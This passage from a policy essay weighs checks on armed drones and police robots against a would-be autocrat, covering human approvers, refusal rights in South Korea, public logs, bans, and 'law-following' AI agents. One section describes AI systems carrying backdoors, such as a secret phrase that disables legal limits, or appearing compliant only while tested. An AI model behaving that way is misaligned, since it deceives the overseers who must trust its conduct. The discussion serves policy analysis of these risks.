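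People at the scene know things that don't appear on a screen. Soldiers in a city can talk to the protesters and may recognize some of them. An operator who sees a man climbing a fence on a screen may correctly judge that pepper spray is lawful against him, without knowing that he is a legislator on his way to vote. If the software divides an illegal operation into hundreds of small decisions, each may look ordinary to the person who approves it.

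A government can punish one person who refuses more easily than it can punish many. It can fire or jail an operator and keep all its machines, but if it jails 500 officers from a force of 1,000, it loses half the force. People who are coerced also do poor work. The Korea Times (2024) reported an allegation that a major who questioned his orders was severely beaten and forced onto a bus to the National Election Commission, where he was supposed to secure the computer servers. The troops sent there stalled until the Assembly had voted, partly by eating instant noodles at a convenience store. A person approving a machine's use of force would find it harder to stall unnoticed, because the software can record how long each decision takes.

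Drones also depend on people who could refuse, including those who charge and repair them, load the tear gas and keep the network running. These people are a check on a long campaign. But they do most of their work before an operation, when they may not know what the drones are for, and a fleet that is already loaded could clear a square before they learned about it.

### Whether law could restore the check

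A legislature could require more than one approver. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the ruler can replace those who refuse. The following figures are for a case in which every approver must agree, each person has a 50% chance of refusing, and everyone decides independently.

| Approvers required | Operation goes ahead if the ruler has three candidates for each post | Operation goes ahead if any refusal is final |
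|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 77% | 25% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.1% |

Two approvers whose refusals are final are about as good a check as ten whom the ruler can replace. But extra approvers also block legitimate force. If each of ten approvers wrongly refused 5 percent of the time, they would stop about 40 percent of justified operations. It would make more sense to require several people to approve sending armed machines to a protest than to make them all agree on each shot in a hostage rescue.

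At least one approver should be someone the ruler did not appoint and cannot dismiss. South Korea did this in July 2025, when it barred soldiers and police from entering the National Assembly without the Speaker's approval, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025). An American state could similarly require a judge's approval before its police sent armed machines to a protest. The judge could still approve too readily, but the ruler could not simply replace the judge.

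Random assignment would make it harder for a ruler to choose a loyalist. A department could draw the approver's name from its whole force on the day of the operation. The draw would have to be final, because a ruler who could keep drawing would find a willing officer after two draws on average. Random assignment would also be expensive, since every officer in the pool would need training on the machines.

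The law can protect people who refuse orders, but South Korea's experience shows how hard such protection is to enact. Soldiers there must obey official orders from their superiors. A bill would limit this duty to "legitimate orders" and let soldiers refuse any that are "clearly unlawful" without harm to their careers, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*. Opposition lawmakers feared that soldiers would abuse the right and disrupt the chain of command. In February 2026 the defense ministry proposed language that let soldiers "raise objections" to an order of disputed legality. The right was still not law in June, when the ministry was considering a procedure in which soldiers would object first and could refuse in certain cases (Hwang, 2026, *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*).

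The lawmakers' fear is reasonable for soldiers under fire, but less so for an operator whose machine can wait. An objection procedure could work well for drones over a protest, as long as the drones did not fire while a lawyer reviewed the order. But "clearly unlawful" is a demanding test for someone who sees only a small part of an operation.

South Korea has also rewarded officers who refused. The Asia Business Daily's *Colonels Who Refused Unjust Orders During 12·3 Martial Law Now Eligible* reports that the government opened special promotions to colonels after President Lee Jae-myung called for promoting officers who had been passive in carrying out illegal orders. That may encourage others to refuse, but Lee could offer promotions only because martial law had failed. An operator deciding whether to refuse during a coup does not know who will control promotions afterward.

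Public logs could restore some visibility. If a department had to publish the number of refusals every hour, without names, other operators and the public would learn during the operation that something was wrong. A log published a month later would help only investigators. Both kinds carry a risk, because a ruler who can see the names in the original records learns whom to remove next time.

Together these measures could make human approval a much stronger check. They would not bring back people at the scene who can see the whole operation, or the deterrent of having to punish half a police force for refusing.

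### Machines that refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues instead propose building the refusal into the software. They want governments to use only "law-following" AI agents, which refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law when they can get away with it.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical from a Supreme Court dissent, in which a President orders the Navy's Seal Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, and the threat of prosecution would give them a reason to, but no court can meaningfully punish an AI system. However, a ruler also cannot pressure an AI system, as he could a soldier, by threatening to harm family or take away a pension.

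A thousand drones running the same software act on one decision, as in the bottom row of the first table, where everyone obeys or everyone refuses. If the software reliably refused illegal orders, it could stop an entire operation at once, which no single officer could do. But if somebody changed it to accept those orders, the whole fleet would obey. The check therefore depends on who can change the software and how many people would notice.

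O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge part of this problem. They ask how anyone could be sure that an AI agent has no "backdoor", such as a secret phrase that switches off its legal limits, or that it follows the law just as well when nobody is watching. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, similarly warned that an AI system might merely appear to comply while being tested. Law-following AI is still an idea at an early stage. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe it as a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

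A law-following machine would also follow a bad law. If a President validly invoked the Insurrection Act, the machine would treat the mission as lawful, just as a court-martial would. Anthropic tries to avoid this by telling Claude that its support for checks and balances need not depend on what the law requires. But that gives the company's judgment more influence over public force, which Defense Secretary Hegseth complained about in 2026. It also raises the question of who may change the company's document. The blogger thezvi pressed this question in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, while accepting that it was too early to make the document hard to amend.

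### Who enforces the rule

A deeper objection to all these safeguards is that a ruler who controls the police and the army can repeal, waive or ignore a rule on armed machines. President Trump replaced his predecessor's limits on security agencies' use of AI with a single memorandum. A ruler willing to have protesters shot is unlikely to be deterred by a statute requiring human approval.

The objection is correct about a ruler whom everyone obeys, but no law could restrain such a ruler. Most rulers cannot count on that much obedience. *The Law of Constitutional Capture* argues that officials follow the basic rules of a legal system because they expect other officials to follow them. A police chief who receives an illegal order has to guess what the judges, the treasury and the other chiefs will do. A clear rule makes it easier for each of them to predict that the others will object.

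The legislators in Seoul had no troops, but their vote gave hesitant soldiers a lawful reason to stop. Under South Korea's constitution, the president could not refuse the Assembly's demand to lift martial law. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that soldiers backed down when legislators told them of the decision. A rule on armed machines could give an operator, a technician or a local commander the same lawful ground to refuse.

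Rules, especially statutes, also delay a ruler who wants to remove them, because repealing a statute takes votes in two chambers and gives opponents time to organize. If the ruler breaks the rule instead, the approvals, waivers and missing records become evidence. That evidence may arrive too late to help the people on the street, as American court rulings on troop deployments did, but it can still affect the next operation. Amnesty International attributes the refusals in Seoul partly to decades of holding people accountable for earlier abuses.

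Rules are most practical when they limit what the government buys before a crisis. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund AI agents only on proof that they follow the law, which an agency would have to provide before deploying them. A ruler who ignores that condition in a crisis would still have only the machines that earlier officials chose to buy.

### Bans and approval rules as political checks

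The main advantage of a ban on armed machines over a rule requiring human approval is that a ruler would need more time and more people to get around it. Under an approval rule, a police department may own hundreds of armed drones and train people to use them. A ruler who wants to bypass reluctant approvers then needs only a few loyal ones, or a software change that lets the drones fire without approval, and outsiders might not notice either change. Under a ban that covers purchases as well as use, the ruler must first find the drones, the money and the instructors, which could take months and would involve many people who might talk.

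A ban is also easier to check. An inspector can count armed robots in a garage but cannot tell by looking at them whether a person will approve each shot. A ban also gives officers a simpler reason to object, because they only have to know that the machine should not be there, without judging whether the approval was careful enough.

However, a ban on police machines does little to restrict the armed forces, which own armed drones for war and will keep them. The remaining options for the military are limits on domestic use, such as the Pentagon's ban on armed drones in support of civil authorities, and limits on command. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that governments buy these systems from more than one supplier. Using more than one supplier would also make it less likely that a single software change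 could redirect the whole force.

A complete ban would also leave officers exposed to the danger in sieges that the California police chiefs described when they opposed AB 2681. A legislature that found this danger too great could let each department keep a few tear-gas robots and require a separate officer for every one in use. Two robots are enough for most sieges but could not clear a city's streets. If the ruler somehow acquired 600, the law would again require 600 officers to operate them. The limit on ownership is more reliable than the staffing requirement, because a software update could let one officer run the whole fleet but could not add robots to it.
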